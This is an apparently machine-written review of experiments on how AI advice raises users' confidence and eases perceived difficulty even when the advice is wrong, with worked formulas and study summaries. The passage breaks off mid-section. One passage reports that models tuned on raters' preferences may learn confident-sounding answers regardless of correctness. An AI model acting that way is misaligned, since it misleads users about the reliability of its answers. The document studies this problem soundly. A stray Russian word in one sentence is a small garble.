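# How the presence of AI advice affects users' confidence and the perceived difficulty of decisions, apart from accuracy

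## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems now advise people who still make the final decision, for example by suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor, a label for a picture, or an answer to a factual question. This advice can change what a person decides, how confident they are that they decided correctly, and how hard the decision seemed. Confidence and perceived difficulty can shift even when the advice is wrong, so researchers have reason to measure them separately from the quality of the decision.

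Suppose two people are asked what pet Asenath keeps in the animated film *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The correct answer is a cat. The first person answers alone. She half remembers a cat, types "cat", and rates her confidence at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. The second person sees an AI's incorrect answer, a capuchin monkey. He types "monkey", rates his confidence at 75, and finds the question fairly easy.

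These two people are invented, but the question, the wrong answer and the rough size of the gap in their confidence come from *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). When no money depended on the answers, average confidence in that study was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 among people who could consult a usually mistaken AI. The man's sense of ease is only an illustration, since the researchers did not ask how hard the questions felt.

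How much of the extra confidence comes from having advice, and how much from the advice being good? When a system is right most of the time, its users often have good grounds for feeling surer, so their confidence alone doesn't show whether they responded to the quality of the answer or simply to having one. The monkey example separates the two because there was no quality to respond to.

### What the words mean

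*AI advice* is an answer or choice that an AI system proposes to a person who makes the final decision. A program that suggests "benign" to a dermatologist gives advice, unlike one that files the diagnosis itself. In *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, Taudien, Fügener and colleagues (2022) describe the same arrangement, in which the person sees the recommendation and may accept it or answer differently.

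*Accuracy* is the share of final answers that are right by an outside standard. Someone who gets two film questions out of six right has an accuracy of one third, regardless of how the answers felt. Researchers sometimes have to construct the standard themselves. For a set of dog X-rays, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, counted an abnormality as present when at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image reported it. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no standard. Accuracy then has no clear meaning, but researchers can still ask people how sure they are and how hard they found the choice.

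*Confidence* is a person's own estimate of how likely their decision is to be right, as in "I'm 80 per cent sure it was a cat". Marcoccia and colleagues measured it on a sliding scale from 0 to 100. Taudien and colleagues offered four verbal steps from "uncertain" to "certain", reasoning that people find words easier than percentages. However, a researcher can compare a stated probability of 80 per cent directly with a success rate, but can't do this with an answer like "rather certain".

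*Perceived difficulty* is a person's own rating of how hard a decision was to make, such as 2 out of 7 for an easy one. It differs from the objective difficulty of the task, which Taudien and colleagues calculate as one minus the accuracy of people working without AI. A picture that 30 per cent of unaided people label correctly therefore has an objective difficulty of 0.7. Showing an AI label beside the picture doesn't change that figure, but it may well make the picture feel easier. Perceived difficulty also isn't simply the inverse of confidence, because a person can struggle for an hour and end up certain, or choose quickly and know it was a guess.

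Researchers have measured confidence more often than difficulty. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers on how people use AI advice. Eight recorded participants' confidence in their decisions, and five recorded mental demand. Mental demand is the nearest common measure to perceived difficulty, but it covers the effort of the whole task as well as the difficulty of the choice.

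*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A person who reports 70 per cent confidence on each of ten answers and gets seven right is well calibrated, while one who reports 90 per cent and gets seven right is overconfident by 20 points. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a cruder measure, subtracting the number of answers participants got right from the number they thought they got right. Someone who guesses five out of six but scored two has overestimated by three. This measure can miss misplaced confidence in individual answers, because a person may guess their total correctly while feeling sure of the answers they got wrong.

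*Over-reliance* is adopting incorrect advice when one would not have made the same error unaided. Someone who would have typed "cat" but types "monkey" because the AI wrongly suggested it has over-relied. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, and that a feeling of trust or comfort does not amount to it.

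Researchers disagree about which behaviour counts as over-reliance. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied, even if they would have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a much narrower rule, under which the person's first answer must have been correct and they must have dropped it for the wrong advice. A третий test falls between the two and counts only people who would not have reached the wrong answer unaided. This test excludes the man who already believed in the monkey but includes the man who would have said "dog" and the man who would have said "I don't know". The narrow rule misses the last man, even though the advice led him into an error.

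### Confidence in what?

"Confidence" can refer to at least three attitudes. A person may be confident in the decision they just made, in their own ability at that kind of task, or in the AI system, which researchers usually call trust. A questionnaire that doesn't distinguish these will give results that are hard to interpret. The questions below show different ways to ask about confidence.

| What the person rates | A question that measures it |
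|---|---|
| The decision | "How confident are you about your answer?" (Marcoccia and colleagues) |
| Their own ability | "How good do you think you are at planning events?" (Colombatto and colleagues) |
| The AI system | "How confident are you in GenAI systems' information for planning this event?" (Colombatto and colleagues) |

The two lower questions come from *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), in which people wrote plans for a camping trip, a dinner party and two work events.

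The three ratings can change independently. A woman who thinks she is hopeless at film trivia but believes the AI is excellent at it may be very sure of an answer she copied. She is confident in the decision because she trusts the AI, and her opinion of her own memory has not changed. A film critic who thinks little of the AI may be just as sure of his answer because he trusts his own knowledge.

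Some questions fit more than one category. After each task, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how confident they had been "in planning this event". Some participants could take this to mean confidence in the plan on the screen, and others confidence in their skill at planning. If ratings rise after advice, it is hard to know which kind of confidence rose.

Trust is also distinct from reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. The two often occur together, but a clerk with a backlog of files may follow a system she doesn't much trust because she has no time to check its advice. Researchers don't always separate the two terms, and some have measured trust by counting how often people accept the advice, which defines an attitude as a behaviour.

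Confidence in a decision is more practical to study here than trust because researchers can measure it in everyone, including people who never saw any advice. Trust in a piece of advice makes sense only for those who received it. Taudien and colleagues therefore gave their trust questionnaire only to the groups with AI advice. Colombatto and colleagues instead asked participants who had not used the system to imagine that they had, but imagined ratings are a weak baseline.

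### Two ways of showing the advice

In the *concurrent* or one-step set-up, the advice appears together with the question. In the *sequential* or two-step set-up, the person answers first, then sees the advice and may revise the answer. Fogliato and colleagues used both with veterinary radiologists, who had to say which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. The one-step group saw the image and the AI's estimates side by side. The two-step group entered a provisional diagnosis, then clicked a button to reveal the estimates and could change the diagnosis.

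Psychologists call the two-step procedure the judge-advisor system, a name from older research on advice between people. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version. For each case, participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and have to pick out the features it mentioned to show that they read it. Finally, they make a second prediction and rate their confidence again.

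The two-step version is much more common. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it and four used the concurrent version (some used both). Researchers favor it because the first answer helps to distinguish reliance from coincidence. If a person sees advice from the start and ends up agreeing with it, they may have relied on it or may have reached the same answer anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes the predictions people make before seeing the AI's in its benchmark for the same reason.

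When a person's first answer already agrees with the AI's advice, the final answer usually stays the same, so it does not show whether the person relied on the AI. The second confidence rating, given after the advice, can still show an influence even when the answer does not change.

The one-step version is more realistic, but it doesn't measure each person's judgment before the advice. Search engines put AI summaries above the results, and writing tools offer suggestions unasked, often before the user has formed a view. Asking for a first answer changes that situation by giving the person a position to defend or abandon. With one-step advice, researchers have to get the baseline from other people who answer the same questions without advice.

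In another common variant, the advice appears only on request. This resembles ordinary chatbot use, but "having the AI" then means that participants can ask it for advice, and some will not.

### Random assignment and the no-advice arm

Suppose a company finds that customers who opened its AI assistant are more confident in their decisions than customers who didn't. This is weak evidence that the assistant made them more confident, because confident people may be more likely to try new software. People may also open the assistant when the question is hard, in which case the comparison understates any effect it had on their confidence.

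Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets advice, so the groups should not differ on average in any other way. Colombatto and colleagues ran their planning task in two studies, one in which 200 participants chose whether to request advice and one in which chance decided for 300 participants. The free-choice study can show who asks for advice and how they feel afterwards, but the randomized study is needed to show that advice *causes* a change in confidence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) applies random assignment in real institutions, including those where the law requires a human to decide, by randomizing case by case whether the official sees the AI's recommendation.

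When participants choose whether to request advice, the effect a study measures depends on what the researcher randomised. Marcoccia and colleagues randomised access to the AI in most of their studies, and participants then chose when to use it. Comparing the whole groups, with and without access, measures the effect of access. Dropping the participants who never asked for advice reintroduces self-selection.

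Random assignment also needs the right groups. To measure the *presence effect*, the change that advice causes whether it is right or wrong, researchers need a *no-advice arm*, a randomly assigned group that makes the same decisions without any AI advice. Suppose everybody in an experiment gets advice, half of it correct and half incorrect, and average confidence is 70 with correct advice and 65 with incorrect advice. The five-point difference is the effect of the advice being correct, but researchers can't tell whether advice raised confidence in the first place without knowing the average for people who got none. If that average would have been 40, incorrect advice raised confidence by 25 points and correct advice by 30, so most of the rise had nothing to do with the advice being right. If it would have been 66, incorrect advice had almost no effect.

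The first answer in a two-step experiment does not fully replace a no-advice arm. People may become more confident the second time just because they have had longer to think or have repeated their answer. A group that answers twice with no advice in between would show how much confidence rises without advice.

Even a well-designed experiment may answer only part of the question. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) randomly assigned participants to solve two brain teasers with no assistance, concurrent assistance or sequential assistance from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's responses were always accurate, so the design cannot separate the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of seeing a correct one. The experiment also measured performance and behaviour, through the puzzles people solved and the prompts they used, rather than confidence or perceived difficulty.

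### Feeling helped and being helped

The distinction matters most to anyone who has to judge an AI assistant. An obvious way to judge one is to ask users whether it helped. At the end of their experiments, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how much the system had helped them make better plans. People can say yes because their plans improved, or because planning felt easier and they took the ease as a sign of quality. A rating alone does not show which reason applies. Raees and Papangelis warn more generally that users' impressions, including their confidence, may not show whether they rely on AI appropriately.

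Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that raters often prefer a confident-sounding response whether or not it is correct. A developer who optimises for these ratings may therefore get an assistant that makes users feel more certain without improving their decisions.

Confidence matters even when decisions get no worse, because it affects what people do next. In Fogliato and colleagues' task, radiologists had to say for every finding whether they wanted a colleague's second opinion. A radiologist who feels sure has less reason to ask for one. So advice could leave a wrong diagnosis unchanged and still do harm, by removing the doubt that would have led someone to check it.

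Making decisions easier is still a benefit, even when accuracy doesn't change. A person who reaches the right decision in five minutes with an assistant, rather than after a bad night's sleep, is better off, and measuring only accuracy would miss this benefit. But if users' ratings of an assistant rise from 5 to 6 out of 7 while their accuracy stays at 60 per cent, the assistant has made deciding more pleasant while four in ten decisions are still wrong.

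## Separating the presence of advice from its correctness

Researchers have to define "having advice" before they can measure how much of a rise in confidence comes from simply having it. Experiments set this up in at least four ways, and a result from one may not hold in another.

### Four kinds of presence

Suppose an accountant is deciding whether an expense is deductible. She may have a chatbot open in another tab, which she can ask or ignore. Her accounting software may mark the expense "deductible" before she has thought about it. A colleague may forward her a note on the tax rule labeled "AI-generated". Or her software may carry an "AI-powered" badge but work exactly as it did last year. Each of these could make her more confident, but for largely different reasons.

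The open tab gives her *access* to advice, as in most of the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. In one experiment, the researchers made all the advice wrong by preparing three incorrect answers to each question and showing one at random to anyone who asked. Participants without access declined to answer 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those with access.

Advice is *displayed* when the software offers it unasked. In the last study by Marcoccia and colleagues, the AI's answer appeared automatically. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 1 per cent of the time with advice and 35 per cent without it. In an otherwise identical study where people had to request the advice, the figures were 2 per cent with it and 32 per cent without. Having to ask seems to have made little difference to people's willingness to answer. Neither study collected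 confidence ratings, so they can't show whether unrequested advice makes people as sure as advice they sought out.

The forwarded note differs from an ordinary note only in its *label*, so any difference in the accountant's reaction comes from what she thinks of AI as a source. The badge on the software creates a *belief* that an AI is helping but provides no advice.

The presence effect is the effect of having access to an actual AI answer or being shown one. It might make people feel surer because the label "AI" impresses them, or because they believe they will do better with AI help.

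### The objection that advice always has content

Advice always recommends something in particular. For example, the answer "a capuchin monkey" names an animal, fits the question about Asenath's pet and sounds specific. Someone who feels more confident after reading it may be responding to those features rather than to having received advice. On this view, the effect of the presence of advice can't be measured separately from the effect of its content.

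The objection is right that advice cannot be present without content, but researchers only have to separate the effect of its presence from its correctness. If a wrong answer raises confidence because it is fluent and detailed, that still counts as an effect of presence, since a right answer can be just as fluent and detailed. An experiment therefore has to ensure that the advice does not depend on the correct answer, but it can keep the content.

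Researchers can assign the correctness of advice at random. For each question, they prepare a right answer and a wrong one of similar length and tone, then randomly choose which one each participant sees. The two groups then face the same questions and have, on average, the same knowledge. If researchers instead let a real system answer, its errors may cluster on the hard questions. People who saw wrong advice would then report low confidence partly because those questions were hard for them too.

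*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 462 working adults compared population sizes and an AI then recommended whichever option they had not chosen. The advice was therefore correct only when the participant's first answer was wrong. Some participants got the recommendation in a warm, personal style that acknowledged their reasoning, and others got it in a neutral style. Analyzing correct and incorrect advice separately showed that the warm style increased the odds of switching by a factor of about 1.5 when the advice was wrong and 1.8 when it was right.

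People who start out wrong may know less about populations and be readier to switch whatever the advice, so those figures aren't a reliable comparison of wrong advice with right advice. Mizrak and colleagues therefore say that their design can't show whether the warm style changed how people responded to the AI's accuracy.

*Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, varies the correctness of advice independently. Cao plans to give about 600 people in China and the United States eight reasoning tasks each, some easy and some difficult, with correct or incorrect recommendations. Participants will rate their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. Every task comes with a recommendation, so the trial can measure the effect of the advice's correctness but not of its presence.

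In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence on a seven-point scale was about 5.8 with correct advice and 5.7 with incorrect advice, a small but statistically detectable difference. The three groups in this comparison saw different explanations, but all of them had advice, so this result also can't show how the presence of advice affects confidence.

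### The same words under different labels

Another reply to the objection is to hold the content of the advice fixed and change only its apparent source. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), two groups received identical advice, marked with an icon of a person for one group and a computer for the other. The researchers told both groups that the source was 80 per cent accurate. They also shifted the advice at random, by a fifth of the answer scale towards the right answer, by a fifth away from it, or not at all. Neither the content of the advice nor its stated accuracy can therefore explain a difference between the groups.

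An "AI" label does not seem to make people more confident. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged comments, some of them fallacious, that were labeled as human, AI or mixed, or left unlabeled. Among the 415 people who correctly identified the label they had seen, confidence did not differ detectably between labels. Trust did differ, averaging 3.69 for comments labeled as human, 2.88 for those labeled as AI and 2.71 for those without a label.

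*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that readers rate the same text as less accurate when it carries an AI label. However, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that the label does not make messages less persuasive. Both studies concern online content rather than advice on a decision, so they apply only indirectly to the accountant's note.

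Some evidence points the other way. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck's *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024) for the finding that just knowing advice comes from an AI can lead people to over-rely on it in risky decisions, even against their own interest. However, people can follow advice without feeling more confident, and the AI label seems a poor explanation for a confidence gap as large as the 46 points in the film experiment.

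### Believing that an AI is helping

A *sham AI* is a system that people believe is working but that does nothing. It best addresses the objection about content because it gives people no answer to respond to. Any effect must come from their belief, as with a sugar pill that a patient thinks is medicine.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told some participants that an AI would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. In the first of two online experiments, they told one group that the system reacted to their errors, another that it read their heart rate and emotions through the webcam, and a control group that nothing would adjust the puzzles. In fact, everyone solved the same 20 puzzles in random order.

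People told the error story expected to perform better and afterwards rated their performance higher. The webcam story had no clear effect on either measure. Average scores were 71 per cent with the error story, 68 per cent with the webcam story and 71 per cent in the control group, with no statistically significant differences. Reported workload hardly changed.

In the second experiment, each of the 75 people in the final sample attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it, and afterwards they still thought they had done better with it. They solved about 61 per cent, or roughly 24 puzzles, in both conditions. The sham AI therefore made the average forecast more accurate by making people less pessimistic, so even an illusion of help can raise confidence without causing overconfidence.

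Telling people that an AI made earlier users perform worse does surprisingly little to remove their optimism about it. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, flashed a letter on a screen for about a twentieth of a second and asked participants which of two letters it had been. They told half of the 64 participants that the AI had improved earlier users' performance, and the other half that it had worsened performance and increased stress. Each participant then did 200 trials with the sham AI supposedly on and 200 with it supposedly off.

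Participants' estimates of their score, averaged from before and after the task, were 142 out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off. The description they had heard made no detectable difference. Both estimates were far too low, since participants got about 90 per cent right, or around 180. Their actual performance was also slightly better with the AI on, with accuracy of 90.1 per cent compared with 89.4 per cent and an average response time of 604 milliseconds compared with 611.

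Kloft and colleagues also asked two questions related to confidence and perceived difficulty. On a scale where 4 was neutral, agreement that the AI "made me more self-confident" averaged 3.4 after the negative description and 4.0 after the positive one. Agreement that it "made the task easier" averaged 3.4 and 4.2. Only the second difference was distinguishable from chance. So participants expected higher scores with the AI but didn't report that it had made them more self-confident, and whether they thought it made the task easier depended on how it had been described to them. Workload ratings were no different with the AI on or off. Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed that an AI was setting the pace.

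The researchers repeated the expectation questions online, without the letter task, with 90 people who all read the negative description. Half had to show that they understood the description before continuing. These people no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall.

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, presented once as ordinary and twice as AI-assisted. Expected performance was 3.6 out of 7 when the mouse was presented as ordinary and about 5.6 each time it was presented as AI-assisted. Workload, usability, speed and errors did not differ reliably.

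In interviews, however, participants described one of the supposed AI mice as "smoother" and "faster". A product team relying on these comments would conclude that the AI had made the task easier, even though the workload questionnaire did not show this. With 28 participants, the study could detect only medium-sized effects, so it may have missed a slight change in how easy the task felt.

These experiments are good evidence that people expect to do better when they believe they have an AI's help. They are much weaker evidence about confidence in a particular decision, because participants estimated their overall scores and relative performance rather than how sure they were of each answer. For perceived difficulty, the workload results are mostly null, though workload covers more than difficulty.

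Kosch and colleagues distinguish two uses of a sham system. Comparing it with no system measures the effect of belief, and comparing it with a working system measures what the working system adds beyond belief. An advice experiment could include a sham group to measure what the advice adds. If a sham badge raised confidence by 3 points and a displayed wrong answer raised it by 15, most of the 15-point rise would come from seeing an answer.

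### Three groups and what they measure

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people who face the same questions to three groups, or *arms*. Group N gets no advice, group C gets correct advice and group W gets wrong advice. For any outcome, such as confidence, the effects of the two kinds of advice are:

dC = mean(C) − mean(N)

dW = mean(W) − mean(N)

The correctness effect is dC − dW. The no-advice average cancels out in this subtraction, so Cao can estimate a correctness effect without a no-advice arm.

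Real systems are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If a system gives correct advice on a share *a* of questions, its average effect is:

a·dC + (1 − a)·dW

This average is what a company would see if it compared customers randomly given its assistant with customers who had none.

dW is a cautious estimate of the presence effect, as long as dC and dW have the same sign. Suppose that seeing any answer raises confidence by *p* points. Correct advice may add another *g* points because it fits with things the person half remembers, and wrong advice may take away *h* points because it clashes with them. Then dC = p + g and dW = p − h. If *g* and *h* are zero or more, *p* lies between dW and dC. With a dW of 15 and a dC of 22, the presence effect is at least 15 points.

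The same reasoning applies to decreases. If correct advice lowers perceived difficulty by 2 points on a 7-point scale and wrong advice lowers it by 1.2, having advice makes the question feel at least 1.2 points easier.

The estimate is no longer conservative when wrong advice is more convincing than right advice. Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, so an AI that says "Sydney" may raise their confidence more than one that says "Canberra". In that case dW is larger than dC, and dC is the safer figure to report. If dC and dW have opposite signs, the experiment has found no effect common to both kinds of advice.

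The film experiment gives a real value for dW, a 46-point rise in confidence when no money was at stake. The share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. When participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, confidence still rose by 36 points and correct answers fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Marcoccia and colleagues did not include an arm with correct advice, so we cannot calculate a correctness effect from their results.

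### A worked example

The following invented figures show how far confidence and accuracy can come apart. Both run from 0 to 100.

| | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No advice (N) | 50 | 55 |
| Correct advice (C) | 72 | 85 |
| Wrong advice (W) | 65 | 35 |
| dC | +22 | +30 |
| dW | +15 | −20 |
| Correctness effect (dC − dW) | 7 | 50 |
| With a system that is right 80% of the time | 70.6 | 75 |
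| With a system that is right 50% of the time | 68.5 | 60 |

The better system raises average confidence by 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 15 = 20.6 points, from 50 to 70.6, and average accuracy by 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 20 points, from 55 to 75. By the same calculation, the worse system raises confidence by 18.5 points and accuracy by 5.

Replacing the better system with the worse one lowers users' accuracy by 15 points but their confidence by only about 2. The drop in confidence is small because correct advice raises confidence by only 7 points over incorrect advice, whereas it raises accuracy by 50. A survey of confidence alone would therefore show little difference between the two systems. Users of the better system are underconfident by 4.4 points, while users of the worse one are overconfident by 8.5.

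A system that is right 40 per cent of the time would leave accuracy at 55, the same as without advice. Confidence would still be 67.8, considerably higher than without advice.

### Users can learn

The example holds dC and dW fixed as the system gets worse. That is reasonable for a short experiment in which participants never learn which answers were right. Over months of use, people may notice the worse system's mistakes and trust it less. Suppose correct advice then raises their confidence by only 12 points and wrong advice by 4. With a system that is right half the time, their confidence would be 58 instead of 68.5, much closer to their actual accuracy.

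*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment on AI systems that sometimes decline to advise, gives some evidence that users' experience with an AI affects whether they accept its advice. The instructions already described selective advice favourably, but acceptance rates among experts in the two groups differed only after they first saw the AI abstain. The researchers found no sign that abstention had changed people's confidence in their own first answers, so users may treat the advice differently without becoming more or less confident in their own knowledge.

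To detect this kind of change, an experiment has to follow the same people over several decisions, as Colombatto and colleagues did in the randomised version of their planning task. The advice group had AI advice for the second and third events, and nobody had it for the first or fourth. Comparing the two groups on the fourth event can show whether earlier advice affected people after it was gone. But the design has no separate groups for correct and wrong advice, so it measures the effect of one system's mixture of good and bad suggestions.

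Learning also limits what a researcher can calculate from a single experiment. If half the advice is wrong, participants may become suspicious, and their dC and dW may underestimate the values for a product that is right 95 per cent of the time. The formula is safest for systems about as accurate as the one participants used.

### "Misplaced Trust", an early three-way comparison

Researchers compared no advice, correct advice and incorrect advice before chatbots became common. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and decide which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. Participants answered some questions without a recommendation and others with the output of a real image-recognition model, shown either alone or with short videos about how the model worked.

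The recommendations came from a real model, so the researchers couldn't randomly assign right and wrong advice for the same picture. Instead, for each condition they chose two questions the model had got right and two it had got wrong, and checked that the two kinds were equally hard. Without advice, participants correctly answered 59.4 per cent of the animal questions the model had got right and 58.0 per cent of those it had got wrong. For the crowd questions, the figures were 72.3 and 71.4 per cent. These gaps are small, so differences in difficulty can't explain much of what follows.

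| Share of right answers | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58.7% | 90.7% | 21.9% |
| Crowds | 71.9% | 90.4% | 35.4% |

Incorrect advice lowered accuracy by about 36 points on both tasks. On the animal task, participants agreed with the model's recommendations 84.4 per cent of the time when they could see them and 50.7 per cent when the recommendations were hidden, which is about what guessing between two options would produce.

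On the animal questions, people rejected 28 per cent of the wrong recommendations when the model had given both animals very low and similar probabilities, and 15 per cent when nothing looked unusual. The 19 participants who knew the most about mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong advice better than most other groups, but this is a small sample.

Because half of the advice was wrong, people were about 2 points worse off with advice than without it on the animal task, and about 9 points worse off on the crowd task. By the formula above, the model needed to be right about 54 per cent of the time to break even on animals and about 67 per cent on crowds. The models' actual accuracy ranged from 72 to 93 per cent across the different kinds of picture, so people using them on ordinary pictures would probably have gained.

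Suresh and colleagues measured trust by whether people agreed with the recommendations. Their data show accuracy in each of the three arms, but not confidence. People who accepted "leopard" as the label for a jaguar may have felt certain, or may have followed the recommendation without much conviction.

### The trap of sorting by the final answer

Even with all three arms in place, a researcher looking for misplaced confidence may be misled by an obvious analysis, which is to compare how sure people with and without advice were of their wrong answers. Advice changes which answers are wrong, so the two groups' confidence is being compared on different sets of answers.

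Suppose a person answers 100 questions. She knows the answers to 50, gets them right and has a confidence of 90 in each. She half knows another 30, gets them wrong and has a confidence of 60 in each. She has no idea about the other 20, gets them wrong and has a confidence of 20 in each. Her average confidence in her wrong answers is (30 × 60 + 20 × 20) ÷ 50 = 44.

Now suppose an AI corrects only the 20 answers she had no idea about, and her confidence on every question stays the same. The remaining wrong answers are the 30 half-known ones, with an average confidence of 60. Her average confidence in wrong answers therefore rises by 16 points, though she doesn't feel surer about any question.

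Among her right answers, average confidence appears to fall from 90 to 70, because 20 answers with a confidence of 20 have joined the group. Her average confidence over all 100 questions is 67 before and after, and the only change is that she got 20 more answers right. An analyst who looked at right and wrong answers separately might still report that advice had made her more confident in her wrong answers and less confident in her right ones.

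Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because the analyst sorts the answers after the advice has affected them. A sound comparison uses the complete groups, or sorts by something fixed beforehand, such as whether the advice was correct or how many unaided people got the question right. Taudien and colleagues' image-classification study includes a regression that sorts by final correctness, so its estimates for wrong answers could partly reflect how the advice changed which answers were wrong.

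## Confidence with and without AI advice

Psychologists knew long before chatbots existed that consulting others can make people more confident. Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, ran three studies of how people decide alone after talking with others. In two of them, people predicted sports results, and talking raised their confidence but not their accuracy. It also didn't make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Confidence also rose when people discussed dilemmas about how much risk to take.

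Participants who learned that others disagreed with them rarely changed their minds or felt less sure. Even those whose partners all disagreed with them often kept both their choice and their confidence. This counts against the explanation that people learn useful things from each other, because disagreement should then have changed their minds or at least lowered their confidence.

Unlike people in a conversation, someone reading an AI's answer on a screen doesn't have to defend their views. The sports result makes it plausible that AI advice also raises confidence without improving accuracy, but establishing that requires experiments with AI advice.

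### Mostly wrong answers about films

The film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues come closest to testing wrong advice alone. All 3,132 participants across the five experiments faced the same six questions and could always decline to answer. The questions concerned small visual details, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details largely missing from internet text so that a language model would tend to make up an answer.

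The advice came from StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash. In Study 1a, participants could send their questions to the live model, which failed to respond about a tenth of the time. The later experiments used stored answers from the same model. From Study 2 onwards, the researchers paid some participants for accuracy.

| Experiment | How people got the advice | Paid for accuracy? | Declined to answer: no AI / AI | Correct: no AI / AI |
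|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (314 people) | Live, on request | No | 36% / 6% | Not reported |
| Study 1b (310) | Stored, on request | No | 44% / 3% | Not reported |
| Study 2 (812) | Stored, on request | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| Study 3 (843) | Stored, on request | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| | | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| Study 4 (853) | Stored, shown unasked | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
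| | | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Two of the researchers read the responses and decided which counted as declining to answer. They included blanks, random typing and "I don't know", but treated a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer.

In every experiment that reports accuracy, the people with AI gave more answers than the people without it and got fewer right. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that some of them must therefore have given up answers they would have got right without the AI. If the AI had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, its mistakes would have replaced "I don't know" and left the number of correct answers unchanged.

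Only Study 2 measured confidence. The 46-point rise already described, from 29.6 to 75.9, comes from the unpaid participants. Paid participants averaged 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

People without AI were close to well calibrated on average, with confidence within 5 points of their accuracy both with and without payments. People with AI were overconfident by 66 points without payments and by 56 points with payments.

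### Whether "I don't know" explains the gap

Someone who types "I don't know" probably gives a confidence rating close to zero. People without AI declined to answer far more often, so these low ratings might have lowered their average confidence and might account for part of the gap.

Declined questions can explain only a small part of the gap in confidence. Without payments, people without AI in Study 2 declined 17 per cent of the questions, and their average rating was 29.6. If every declined question was rated 0, their average for the questions they answered would be 29.6 ÷ 0.83, or about 36. The same correction raises the average with AI from 75.9 to 77, so the gap would shrink from about 46 points to about 41. With payments, the corrected averages would be 48 and 75, a gap of about 27 points.

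These corrected gaps are probably too small. People tend to decline the questions they know least about, so removing those questions makes the group without AI look more confident than it would have if everyone had answered every question.

People in Study 2 saw the advice only if they asked for it, so the comparison may also be distorted by questions on which they didn't ask. The effect is small, because without payments they asked on an average of 5.44 of the six questions, or 91 per cent. If the option to ask had no effect on confidence when people didn't use it, seeing an answer raised confidence by 46.4 ÷ 0.91, or about 51 points.

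### Was the advice always wrong?

One of the 18 stored answers gives the turtle's color as green, which the researchers' answer key accepts. Another describes white football uniforms with dark blue trim, and the key accepts "white". Someone who copied every stored answer would have scored either 6 or 11 per cent, depending on how the researchers marked the uniform answer.

In Study 4, where the answers appeared without participants asking for them, unpaid participants scored 7 per cent. They would have scored about the same by copying every answer, but accuracy alone can't show that they did.

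So one or two of the 18 stored answers were correct, far too few to account for a 46-point rise. Wrong advice caused nearly all of the rise, which is strong evidence that advice doesn't have to be right to make people more confident.

The model's errors are weak evidence of how current assistants perform. When the researchers tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three correctly named Asenath's pet as a cat, but none correctly named the car that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers wanted to know what people do with an unreliable answer, and an older or weaker model was better suited to that.

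### What payments changed

Paid participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and their pay didn't change if they declined to answer. Someone who thinks they have a probability *p* of being right therefore expects to gain 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents by answering, which is positive only if *p* is above one half.

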